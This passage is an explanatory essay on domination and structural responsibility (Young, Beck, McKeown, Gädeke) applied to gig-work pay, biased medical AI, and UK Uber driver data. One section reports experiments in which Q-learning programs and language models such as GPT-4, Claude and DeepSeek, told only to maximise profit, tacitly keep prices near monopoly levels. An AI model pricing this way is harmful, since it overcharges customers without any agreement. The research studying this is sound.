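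Danaher answers the objection that people can switch the apps off with the story of Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. In 2014, she wrote that an average person's marketing data was worth about 10 cents and a pregnant woman's about $1.50. She avoided paying for baby things by credit card, browsed with the anonymity software Tor, and asked relatives not to mention the pregnancy on social media. She unfriended an uncle who mentioned it in a private message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a stroller, a sign in the shop warned that staff had to report excessive purchases to the authorities.

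This shows that opting out can be very hard, but it is less clear that anyone dominated Vertesi. The marketers who wanted her data had presumably not written the rule about gift cards. The same difficulty affects the idea of adding up small interferences. In a care institution, the same staff may control when a resident gets up, eats and goes out, so their power over the resident accumulates, but the companies behind an alarm, a map and a fitness app may not share their power. Danaher's definition also requires each instance to be a genuine case of domination, and a reminder to go for a run is not one if you can safely ignore it.

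In a later handbook chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), Danaher argues that government by algorithm can liberate people as well as enslave them.

A warehouse worker whose job depends on software cannot easily ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes workplaces where algorithms, which Yanis Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses", have replaced human bosses. The algorithms assign workloads and set targets, and they dismiss workers who miss those targets or cut their paid hours. Workers typically cannot contest these decisions. The encyclopedia suggests this may be a modern counterpart to traditional mastery, but without an agent as master.

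Whether the software itself could be the dominator depends on what a dominator needs. Sparks and Jayaram say it could not, because algorithms have no will or intentions. Hoye and Monaghan, whom Danaher discusses, call large data systems "functionally agentless", because it is difficult to trace their actions to any person's instructions. Danaher is willing to extend the concept of domination to nonhuman masters. But a decision can be hard to trace even when someone could have prevented it. The warehouse's owners chose the algo-boss and can presumably overrule it or switch it off. A program would be a more plausible dominator if it could pursue its goals against the wishes of both its owners and the workers, but nothing in these examples suggests that it can.

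### What the structural part adds

In nearly all these arguments, the dominator is ultimately a company. Muldoon and Raekstad identify the firms behind delivery and ride-hailing apps, Aytac identifies social media companies, and Maas identifies developers and the organisations that use their systems. Hoeksema discusses infrastructure, but largely because of the power it gives the companies that own it. Pettit and Lovett could accept most of this, since they already hold that agents dominate through structures.

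One way to test whether domination is structural is to ask whether it would continue under a new owner. Hamilton counts the forced sale of TikTok in the United States as a check on power because it makes the algorithm's influence subject to US legislators. But the new owners would still decide what users see, and users would find it just as hard to leave. An agent-centred account can describe this as one dominator replacing another, but a structural account explains why we should have expected it.

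That explanation affects which remedies look promising. A fine or an easy way to switch to a rival might be enough if the problem is one badly run company. But if any company in the same position would have the same power, people need rights against all such companies, or a share in controlling them.

The structural part goes beyond Pettit's account only where nobody holds the power. Examples are the combined effect of many unconnected apps on someone's life and the general level of pay in variant B. Suppose the couriers there could read the pay formula, talk to a person who could correct mistakes, and appeal to an independent body if a company blocked their accounts. Each company would then have much less power over them, but they would still earn $10.13 an hour. Calling that domination requires an argument about markets, such as Gourevitch's or Roberts's, which the software does little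 to strengthen.

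## Who is responsible for an injustice nobody intended

People can disagree about whether the couriers suffer domination and still agree about who should do something about their pay. In *Nobody to Shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) discuss cases in which people seem subject to power but nobody in particular seems responsible for it. Hayward would still call such cases domination, while Lukes thinks domination always involves an agent. But both distinguish moral responsibility, which makes someone liable or blameworthy, from political responsibility for results that many people help to produce without necessarily being at fault.

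Young similarly distinguishes between what she calls the liability model and the social connection model. Her main example is the campaign against sweatshops in the clothing trade.

### The liability model

Under the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they meet the usual conditions for blame, so they can reduce or escape responsibility by showing that they had no choice or that their ignorance was excusable. A company can count as a single agent for this purpose.

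Young thinks sweatshops give many grounds for this kind of blame. She describes factories where girls as young as 13 work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and where workers who try to organise risk dismissal or a beating. She blames the managers responsible and the governments that fail to enforce their own labour laws. She wants to keep the liability model but doubts it is enough, because it mainly covers people who deal directly with the workers.

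Much of the power and profit in the clothing trade lies with companies further up the supply chain. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised a chain of small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. Companies at the top of such a chain often have no legal responsibility for conditions at the bottom.

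*Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* describes a similar difficulty with outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms. These create "not-quite-arm's-length" relationships, in which it is hard to look back and find a specific act by a blameworthy person. According to the paper, Young's social connection model suits such businesses better in many ways.

### The social connection model

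Under the social connection model, people share responsibility for a structural injustice because their actions contribute to the processes that produce it. Young compares this with the responsibilities of a teacher or a citizen. Calling a teacher responsible for a class does not accuse her of anything. Similarly, shoppers can be responsible for helping to improve conditions in clothing factories even though, according to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), they do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes.

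Young lists five features of this kind of responsibility, one of which is that it singles nobody out. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers, the manager and the thugs are guilty of crimes. But convicting them does not relieve the clothing brands and their customers of responsibility for the poor conditions common throughout the trade.

It also requires people to judge background conditions. A court usually treats a crime as a departure from an acceptable state of affairs, which it then tries to restore. Young thinks the normal state of affairs may itself be unjust. In the clothing trade, for example, big brands normally focus more on advertising than on factory workers, and unemployment near the factories is normally so high that even very bad jobs attract many applicants.

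Social connection responsibility mainly concerns the future. A structural injustice continues until people change the processes behind it, unlike an oil spill, which is over by the time a court awards compensation. Anti-sweatshop activists therefore rarely ask for a factory to close, since two more would, in Young's view, probably open elsewhere.

People also share this responsibility. Young follows the philosopher Larry May in distinguishing shared from collective responsibility. A corporation may have collective responsibility for something even if none of its members is individually responsible. When responsibility is shared, each person has some of it, but nobody can work out exactly which part of the result is theirs.

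Finally, people can meet this responsibility only through collective action. One shopper's boycott will not change how a brand treats its workers, but shoppers can join others to press for new laws or buying policies. In April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour conditions.

In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) argues that these features do not clearly separate the two models. For example, parents who neglect a child together share liability, and a judge who sentences a malnourished person for stealing food should consider the background conditions. Beck prefers to distinguish responsibilities by what people have to do. Interactional responsibility concerns how they treat others directly, while structural responsibility concerns changing the conditions in which everyone acts. He also thinks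 structural responsibility does not always require connection. If a government brutally repressed the people of a completely isolated country, outsiders could have a duty to help change its institutions.

Beck's distinction is clearer and keeps Young's main point. An employer who treats every worker decently may still have a duty to help change the labour market.

### Young's four guides

Most people contribute to many injustices, and Young accepts that nobody can work on them all. She offers four guides to what each participant should do. According to a report by Carnegie Council, a US organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, she said in a talk that these guides help people decide where to put their energies.

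- Power is the ability to influence the processes that cause the injustice. People with more of it should do more.
- Privilege is the benefit people get from those processes. Those who benefit can often afford to change their habits and support reform.
- Interest is a person's own stake in ending the injustice. Its victims usually have the strongest interest and know most about how it works.
- Collective ability is the capacity to act through a group, such as a union or a university, that can already influence the outcome.

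The guides can conflict. Beck points out that powerful people often have an interest in keeping things as they are. Countries that export fossil fuels, for example, have a lot of power over climate policy and a financial reason to resist change. Lacking an interest in change probably does not excuse anyone, but it helps predict who will need pressure from others before they act.

### Whether people who fail this duty deserve blame

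Young held that people who fail to meet their political responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. Martha Nussbaum objected in 2009 that this cannot hold over time. Suppose someone has a duty this year to help change an unjust practice and is able to, but does nothing. Next year, it seems reasonable to blame them. If nobody could ever blame them, it is hard to see how they had a duty.

Bulgan and Gentile report two objections from Robert Goodin and Christian Barry. One is that people have little motivation to take responsibility for the future if they know nobody will find them guilty afterwards. The other is that the reasons for not holding people responsible for the past also apply to the future. The second seems weaker, at least where the reason is ignorance. Someone who did not know how a factory treated its workers may have an excuse for the past, but not for what they do after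 finding out.

Young has two replies to the demand for blame. The first is that nobody can avoid taking part in large social structures, so merely taking part is not a fault. Nussbaum can accept this, because she would blame people for failing to help change the structures. Young's second, practical reply is that people who feel accused tend to become defensive and look for someone else to blame, which is easy when many others are involved.

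Beck thinks the best way to motivate people is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what they already know. Someone who has just learned about sweatshops may respond better to a gentle explanation. But many people now know about such injustices and still do nothing, and blame may work better on them.

Young also wrote that we should not blame people who try to correct an injustice and fail, although we may criticise those who do nothing, do too little or make things worse. Beck sees no reason why this criticism could never amount to blame. He imagines a rich person who spends heavily on lobbying for policies that deepen an injustice. It would be strange to call this person blameless because the injustice was structural.

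Nussbaum's objection therefore seems correct, but Young can accept it without giving up much. She can still say that buying a shirt or joining a delivery app is not a fault, as long as she adds that knowingly refusing to help change an unjust practice can be one.

### Whether a duty shared by everyone binds anyone

The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote of Germany after the Second World War: "Where all are guilty, nobody is". She thought talk of collective guilt helped hide the people who had committed crimes. A similar problem could arise for Young. If millions of people share a duty, each can wait for the others to act, and none has clearly failed.

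Young replies that the shares are unequal and that the four guides help to distinguish them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also holds that responsible citizens must decide for themselves how much they can do, though others may criticise their decision. The duty to give to charity similarly doesn't specify an amount, but a rich person who never gives anything has failed to meet it.

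This reply works for people who do nothing and for those who actively make an injustice worse, but it is less helpful to someone who signs a petition and wonders whether that is enough.

Someone may also want to join a campaign and find that none exists. Young answers that people can start by persuading others. For example, a person could try to convince neighbours that homelessness is an injustice and not just a misfortune, and that they all take part in the processes that cause it. One person can do this alone, even if success depends on what others do next.

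### Whether the duty burdens victims

Young argues that the victims of structural injustice share responsibility for changing it. Garment workers, for example, have the strongest reason to improve their factories, and they know one another and the working conditions. She cites research that found employers' schemes for monitoring factories were often ineffective or harmful when they did not properly involve workers. But she adds that where workers have no effective right to organise, they need outsiders to publicise their complaints, pressure employers and give material help.

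According to Bulgan and Gentile, David Owen thinks justice requires listening to what the people most affected know and also giving them a central role in decisions. Sweatshop workers, for instance, may oppose a boycott that would cost them their jobs.

Critics may still find it unfair to give victims another task. Young can reply that she is not blaming them. Under her model everyone else remains responsible too, whereas blaming victims under the liability model usually excuses everyone else.

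This reply is harder to accept if Nussbaum is right that people who fail their duty eventually deserve blame, because a garment worker who never joined a union would then seem to deserve it too. Arendt's work suggests a solution. As Beck explains, she held that political responsibility requires some political power, and that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse. Few workers are completely powerless, but one who risks a beating for organising has a much better excuse than a retail executive who risks a slightly lower profit.

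### McKeown's three types of structural injustice

McKeown uses differences in power to decide who deserves blame. Bulgan and Gentile summarise the typology in her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024):

- Pure structural injustice arises entirely from social processes, and no powerful agent could remedy it.
- Avoidable structural injustice is one that powerful agents could remedy but do not, although they are not keeping it going on purpose.
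- Deliberate structural injustice is one that powerful agents keep going on purpose, because they benefit from exploiting a disadvantaged group.

Powerful agents bear moral responsibility for avoidable and deliberate injustices because, unlike ordinary participants, they cannot claim that acting differently would change nothing. No single purchase by a shopper would change a garment worker's life, but a multinational company may know about bad working conditions and be able to improve them. McKeown holds that ordinary citizens are not morally responsible for the injustice but have a political responsibility to develop solidarity with those who suffer it.

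Rossella De Bernardi doubts that an injustice is still structural if particular agents intentionally cause it or could change it. One answer is that these agents may depend on conditions they did not create. A retailer might keep wages low on purpose, but it could not do so without high unemployment and weak labour laws.

Vittorio Bufacchi wants McKeown to say more about intention and foreseeability, which matter most at the boundary between avoidable and deliberate injustice. A company may foresee that its policy will keep workers poor, and profit from the result, without having adopted the policy for that reason. Mara Marin worries that McKeown relies too much on powerful agents to bring about change that less powerful people may be able to achieve together.

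The courier example shows that the classification also depends on which agents we count. In variant B, the injustice looks pure if we consider only the three competing companies, but avoidable if we include a legislature that could set a minimum fee. Since states can change most market rules, pure structural injustice may be rare within one country. It may be more common across borders, where no single government can make rules for everyone.

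In variant A, the low pay is avoidable if the single owner is too busy to think about it, and deliberate if the owner keeps it low to profit from people who have nowhere else to work.

### Gädeke on who should fight domination

In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) warns that people can reproduce domination while trying to end it. She considers three common grounds for assigning responsibility: the outcomes people produce, their capacity to help, and their social connection to an injustice. She thinks none of them fully deals with this danger. In a hypothetical case, a wealthy foundation might have the greatest capacity to help a group of couriers, but if it negotiated their pay without consulting them, they would still have no say.

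Gädeke assigns political responsibility to everyone who occupies a position within a structure of domination, including the dominators, the people they dominate, and the peripheral agents whose everyday behaviour supports the dominators' power. All of them must acknowledge their position and try to undermine it, because just using it reaffirms it. For example, an employer who raises wages as a favour is still using the power to set them, whereas one who signs a binding agreement with a union gives up some of that power.

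Bystanders who do not help reproduce domination have a more limited duty to support the struggle against it. This duty accounts for the case of Beck's isolated country, which is hard to explain with Young's model.

Gädeke also separates political responsibility from moral responsibility for how people act within a structure of domination. Vrousalis similarly holds that people can have unjust power without being to blame for having it. A husband under traditional marriage law, for instance, did not write the law and may have treated his wife well. He could have been blameless for having power over her and still had a duty to help change the law.

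This view assumes that people can change a structure from within it. In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin criticises the common idea that structures mainly prevent change, so that change has to come from outside. She argues that actions can transform structures because structures give actions their social meaning. For example, when couriers all log off at dinner time, others can recognise this as a strike because of the position couriers hold. If the same number of customers closed the app, others would see only people deciding not to order.

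### Responsibility for biased medical AI

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply Young's model to AI in health care. They see this as a case of the problem of many hands, made worse because many technologies are involved and even the engineers may not be able to explain a program's results.

Bias can also enter before an engineer does any work. Developers first choose a medical problem to work on, based partly on where there is money and data. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Most of the American medical data that developers use to train AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. Once a program is ready, a well-equipped hospital may use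 it to assist its doctors, while a poorer one may have to rely on it more heavily, even if it does not work well.

Lin and Chen therefore extend responsibility beyond engineers to company leaders, governments, researchers and ordinary citizens. They want people from marginalised groups to help choose which problems developers work on, and they want institutions to collect more representative data. They also recommend citizens' panels whose members reflect the population and have time to study the issues.

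One of their examples involves pain from osteoarthritis of the knee. Patients of colour and patients with lower incomes or less education report more pain than others, and doctors' assessments of their X-rays do not fully explain the difference. Pierson and colleagues trained an AI system on X-rays from a diverse group of patients to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the severity that doctors assigned. Its predictions explained much more of the difference. The X-rays evidently contained signs of disease that the standard guidelines missed. Researchers had developed those guidelines decades earlier, mostly from white British patients.

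The engineers' choice of what to predict was crucial, but they could make it only because others had collected diverse X-rays and asked patients about their pain. The example therefore supports dividing responsibility, with a large share for engineers.

Lin and Chen's claim about ordinary people is less convincing. They think people contribute to biased AI by using services that rely on it and by passively letting others make decisions about it. But a patient in an emergency room does not choose the hospital's software. And if failing to intervene is enough to make someone a contributor, almost everyone contributes to almost every injustice, and connection to an injustice no longer helps identify who is responsible for it. It would be more useful to begin with the hospital managers who buy the software and the officials who approve it.

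### A shared duty to examine AI and its standards

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility includes being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect. This makes her cautious about the common proposal to have a human check an AI system's decisions, because someone who cannot follow how the system reached a decision cannot justify the result. The person checking would need to understand the system, know the relevant moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to think.

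Buddeberg combines Young's model with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all people share a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them, and make sure that someone takes on solving them. This responsibility comes before any particular job or legal duty. If every engineer, manager and regulator has followed the rules and people still suffer an injustice, Apel's view implies that there is more to do, because the rules or the division of tasks may be wrong.

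One part of this shared duty is to examine how companies develop and use AI. Buddeberg draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant about the people whose labour makes AI possible. Workers who label data, especially in East Africa and South-East Asia, often have very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Buddeberg compares their conditions with those in the sweatshops Young discusses, but finds a consumer boycott less promising for AI, because very few users know how much human labour goes into it and because it is now much harder to avoid than cheap clothes.

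The other part is to examine the standards by which people judge AI, as Branford and Kraft do when they criticize AI benchmarks. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and promote innovation, and Buddeberg thinks the public should keep discussing which should come first when the two conflict. People should also discuss what they want from doctors and teachers before AI takes over more of their work.

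Buddeberg does not reject legal liability, but new laws can be slow to arrive. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

One weakness of public discussion, as Buddeberg acknowledges, is that much of it takes place on social media controlled by powerful technology companies. She replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but people still have to decide where their efforts will do the most good. Young's guide of collective ability suggests working through bodies that do not depend on these companies for an audience, such as unions and legislatures.

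### Assigning tasks in the courier example

The table applies Young's four guides to variant B, in which three competing apps cut the fee by 50 cents an order. Most couriers are assumed to depend on this income, which would make their low pay an injustice.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in higher pay | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Over their own app, but not over general pay | Any profit that competition leaves them | Weak | Could act through a trade association |
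| Programmers | Over what the software measures | Probably better paid than couriers | Weak | Can raise concerns together |
| Customers | Very little each | Up to 50 cents saved per order | Weak | Low, except for bulk buyers |
| Couriers | Very little each | None | Strong | High if they can organise |
| Lawmakers | Over all three apps | Not dependent on delivery work | Depends on voters | High |

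Lawmakers have the clearest task, because only they can bind all three companies. A minimum fee of about $6.67 would restore earnings of $15 an hour, which going back to the old fee would not do. It would cost the companies or their customers $5,850 an hour in total if the number of orders stayed the same.

No owner can afford to pay $6.67 unless the others do too, but each can publish what couriers earn and support a legal minimum for pay. An owner who spends money lobbying against that minimum does something worse than paying the going rate, and on Nussbaum's view deserves blame for it.

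Programmers cannot decide what a company pays, but they can make the software calculate couriers' hourly earnings with waiting time counted in the hours. Once managers see that figure every morning, they can no longer claim not to know it. In variant C, where programs learn to set the fees, programmers should also test how a program treats idle couriers before a company uses it.

A customer who tips about $2.17 makes up the shortfall on one delivery. If every customer did this on every order, earnings would return to $15, but couriers could not rely on the tips. Customers would help more by supporting the minimum fee and accepting that delivery may cost more. A university or large office that orders many meals could follow Milwaukee's example and buy only from apps that meet certain pay standards.

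A courier who logs off alone in protest gives up $10.13 an hour and raises the others' earnings by less than a cent. The couriers' task is therefore to organise, compare their pay records and decide what to demand. If a company might block the organisers' accounts, the other participants should help protect the organisers.

The guides are less definite about how much each person should do. A rich customer and a disabled customer on a low income may each save 50 cents an order, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to contribute equally. Privilege has to include what people can afford, and Young gives no formula for that.

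The guides also do not determine what the couriers should ask for. Suppose a minimum fee of $6.67 makes delivery more expensive and orders fall by a fifth, to 2,160 an hour. If all 1,200 couriers keep working, each earns about $12 an hour, which is more than $10.13. But the companies might admit only 720 couriers, enough for each to make three deliveries an hour. They would earn $20 an hour, and the other 480 would earn nothing. Some couriers would then have a strong interest in supporting the higher minimum, and others in opposing it. Young's model gives all of them a part in the decision, but they would need a further principle of fairness to make it.

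## Experiments with pricing software that learns to keep prices high

In variant C of the courier example, three companies' learning programs settle on the same fee. The example is invented, but economists have run many experiments in which learning programs set prices in simulated markets. The programs often end up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody programmed them to cooperate and they could communicate only through their prices.

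### Two learning programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two companies selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, where neither company could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93.

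Each company used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. Each one estimates the total profit from that choice, with later profit counting for slightly less. After every round, the program updates the estimate for the choice it has just made. In the main version of the experiment, the rule was:

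new estimate = 85% of the old estimate + 15% of (this round's profit + 95% of the best estimate for the next round)

At the start, the program has no information about demand and chooses prices at random. It gradually makes fewer random choices and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

To measure the results, Calvano and colleagues used a profit index:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

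Suppose companies would earn profits of 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, and they earn 140. The index is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8, so they have gained 80% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing.

The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings for how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main version it was 0.85 with two companies, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

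### Whether the programs punish price cuts

High prices may just mean that the programs have failed to learn. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for cases where companies keep prices high because a price cut would provoke a response that makes the cut unprofitable. Tacit collusion is collusion without an explicit agreement.

Calvano and colleagues looked for such a response by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its own price. A program that had been charging 1.78, for example, dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both programs then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it.

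The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. They found that prices were close to competitive when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. This supports their conclusion because punishment cannot work under those conditions.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, after repeating the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Their programs also charged high prices, averaging 0.67 on an index that uses prices instead of profits. A forced price cut had the same effect as before. But when the researchers forced a program to raise its price, which does its rival no harm, the rival usually cut its own price in much the same way. In about nine out of ten pairs, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point, so the return after a price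 cut is not evidence of a special response to cheating.

The researchers also matched each program with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. About 77% of the programs undercut this rival within four rounds, which suggests that they had not learned to avoid undercutting when it would be punished. Against its usual partner, a program could have increased its profit by 17.5% on average with the best possible strategy. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

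Calvano and colleagues and their critics, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, agree that prices are high. The critics also accept that a simple one-round price cut usually loses money, and that the other program's response may discourage it. But the critics' evidence is stronger on whether punishment is what keeps prices high, because they calculated the best strategy of any kind, while Calvano and colleagues tested only some kinds of price cut.

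Much simpler software can also keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand and then choose the price that looks most profitable, without threatening or punishing competitors. One explanation is that if a program ignores competitors when estimating demand, it may underestimate how many customers the seller would lose by charging more.

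### Language models with ordinary instructions

Q-learning is slow: with typical settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilize, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, and according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced programs sometimes learn much faster. Language models avoid most of the delay because they come already trained on large amounts of text.

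Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, or tell it that its competitor was a computer program.

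The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The profit prompt added a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead said that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and allowed risky or aggressive experiments. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the profit prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopolist. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the reported profits give an index of about 0.55.

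The difference did not depend on new information. When the researchers asked the model whether a lower price would usually increase sales, its answer was always yes with either prompt. They also tried adding to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit was better than later profit. In theory this should make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed.

The model's notes sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war. Such notes may not reflect what determines the price, so the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These effects are small, but they show that the content of the notes influenced prices.

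In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the profits gave an index of about 0.43. The newer model was less successful at keeping profits high, but it still charged well above the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even with a small model based on DeepSeek-R1, in experiments that started close to the competitive price.

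### Different sellers and different software

Most of these experiments used identical sellers, which real markets rarely have. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two DeepSeek-R1 sellers focused on long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's prices. The finding about data is relevant to US litigation over rent-pricing software, which concerns information shared between landlords. Prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level when one seller was a Q-learning program. They were 36% above it with three DeepSeek sellers, but only 3% above it with five.

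In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested inexpensive models from four developers in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs for some combinations.

| Models setting the four prices | Profit index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
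| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profits and the highest prices. They charged so much that many customers bought nothing. A low profit index therefore does not always mean that customers are getting a good deal. The average for the fully mixed market is also misleading, because ten runs ended near the competitive outcome and three ended near the monopoly one.

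In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. The seller that does most to raise prices may therefore not gain the most. Power and privilege, two of Young's guides to responsibility, can thus belong to different companies. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so these results are a poor guide to how the developers' best models would behave.

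Whether prices stay high also depends on how a company uses a model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, and 25 ended near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round. Competition between them pushed prices down when they instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range from which their prices were drawn at random.

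High prices can fall when a pricing program faces a new competitor, even one that uses the same kind of software. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained with different partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. But the programs kept learning and recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. Replacing one seller's software might therefore help customers only temporarily.

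The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues tested random changes in demand and sellers that came and went, but only one at a time. They did not test lasting changes in one company's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was an attempt to win customers or a response to lower costs. The number of available prices may matter too. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.7 with 100 possible prices, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only 0.24 on their price-based index. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds, which may explain part of the difference. These experiments show that learning programs can keep prices high, but they cannot measure how often this happens in practice.

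### Responsibility and domination

Companies can overcharge customers without agreeing or even intending to, and this is the most important result for the dispute about responsibility. Fish and colleagues describe a well-meaning merchant who asks a language model whether it would collude with other sellers. GPT-4's answer was no, but several merchants could rely on that answer and still end up charging collusive prices. This supports Young's view that people who pursue ordinary goals within accepted rules can together cause a harm that none of them wanted.

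As in variant C, people at each company still chose to let software pursue profit, and they also chose the model, the prompt and the data. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The first companies to use such software may have had no reason to expect high prices. That excuse is weaker now that researchers have published these experiments and a company can run similar tests before using a program.

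These companies also lack the excuse of the managers in variant B, who would go out of business if they gave up any more money. In the worked case, a company earning 140 could give up 40 and still make the competitive profit. If learning programs held down couriers' pay in a similar way, the apps could afford to pay more.

High prices are not the same as domination, though. Customers in the simulated market can choose to buy nothing. That may be easy if the product is a concert ticket and impossible if it is insulin, and the two cases would differ under Bryan's account. Lovett and Pettit would count the companies as a team only if their managers knowingly relied on one another, which the experiments do not require. If the critics of the punishment theory are right, the programs are not enforcing a shared plan either.

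It is also uncertain how far the results apply to work. The programs in these experiments set prices for customers, whereas a delivery app also sets couriers' pay. Software might learn to keep pay low for similar reasons, but testing this would require experiments or field data on pay.

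## Field data on algorithmic pay and automated hiring

The most detailed field data on algorithmic pay in the United Kingdom come from Uber drivers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained the data without Uber's agreement, by using their right under UK law to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, helped them do this. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, which the researchers had to clean and combine. Fifteen drivers met the researchers to discuss what to measure.

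Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share of each, at first 20% and later 25%. It began introducing dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so its share varies from trip to trip.

### Hourly pay and waiting time

A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts only the time drivers spend on the way to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time they spend logged in waiting for a request. The table compares average pay in the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel and insurance.

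| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall seems to come from more time spent waiting. Dividing the first row by the second implies that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and about 53% afterwards. The couriers in the invented example also lost more to waiting than to the fee cut. Some Uber drivers blamed a recruitment drive, which one of them thought had brought in 10,000 new drivers. Extra drivers cost Uber very little because it does not pay them to wait.

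Individual drivers' results varied widely around the averages. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Those whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them, but the researchers found no clear difference in hours or experience.

The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, and the researchers had no comparison group of drivers on the old system. The 258 drivers had also signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the country.

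### Uber's share of the fare

When journalists reported that Uber had kept as much as 47% of some fares, a spokesman replied that this was not the case when averaged over a week, and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that the mean share per trip was still 25%, which gives his reply some support, but that the median had risen from 25% to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

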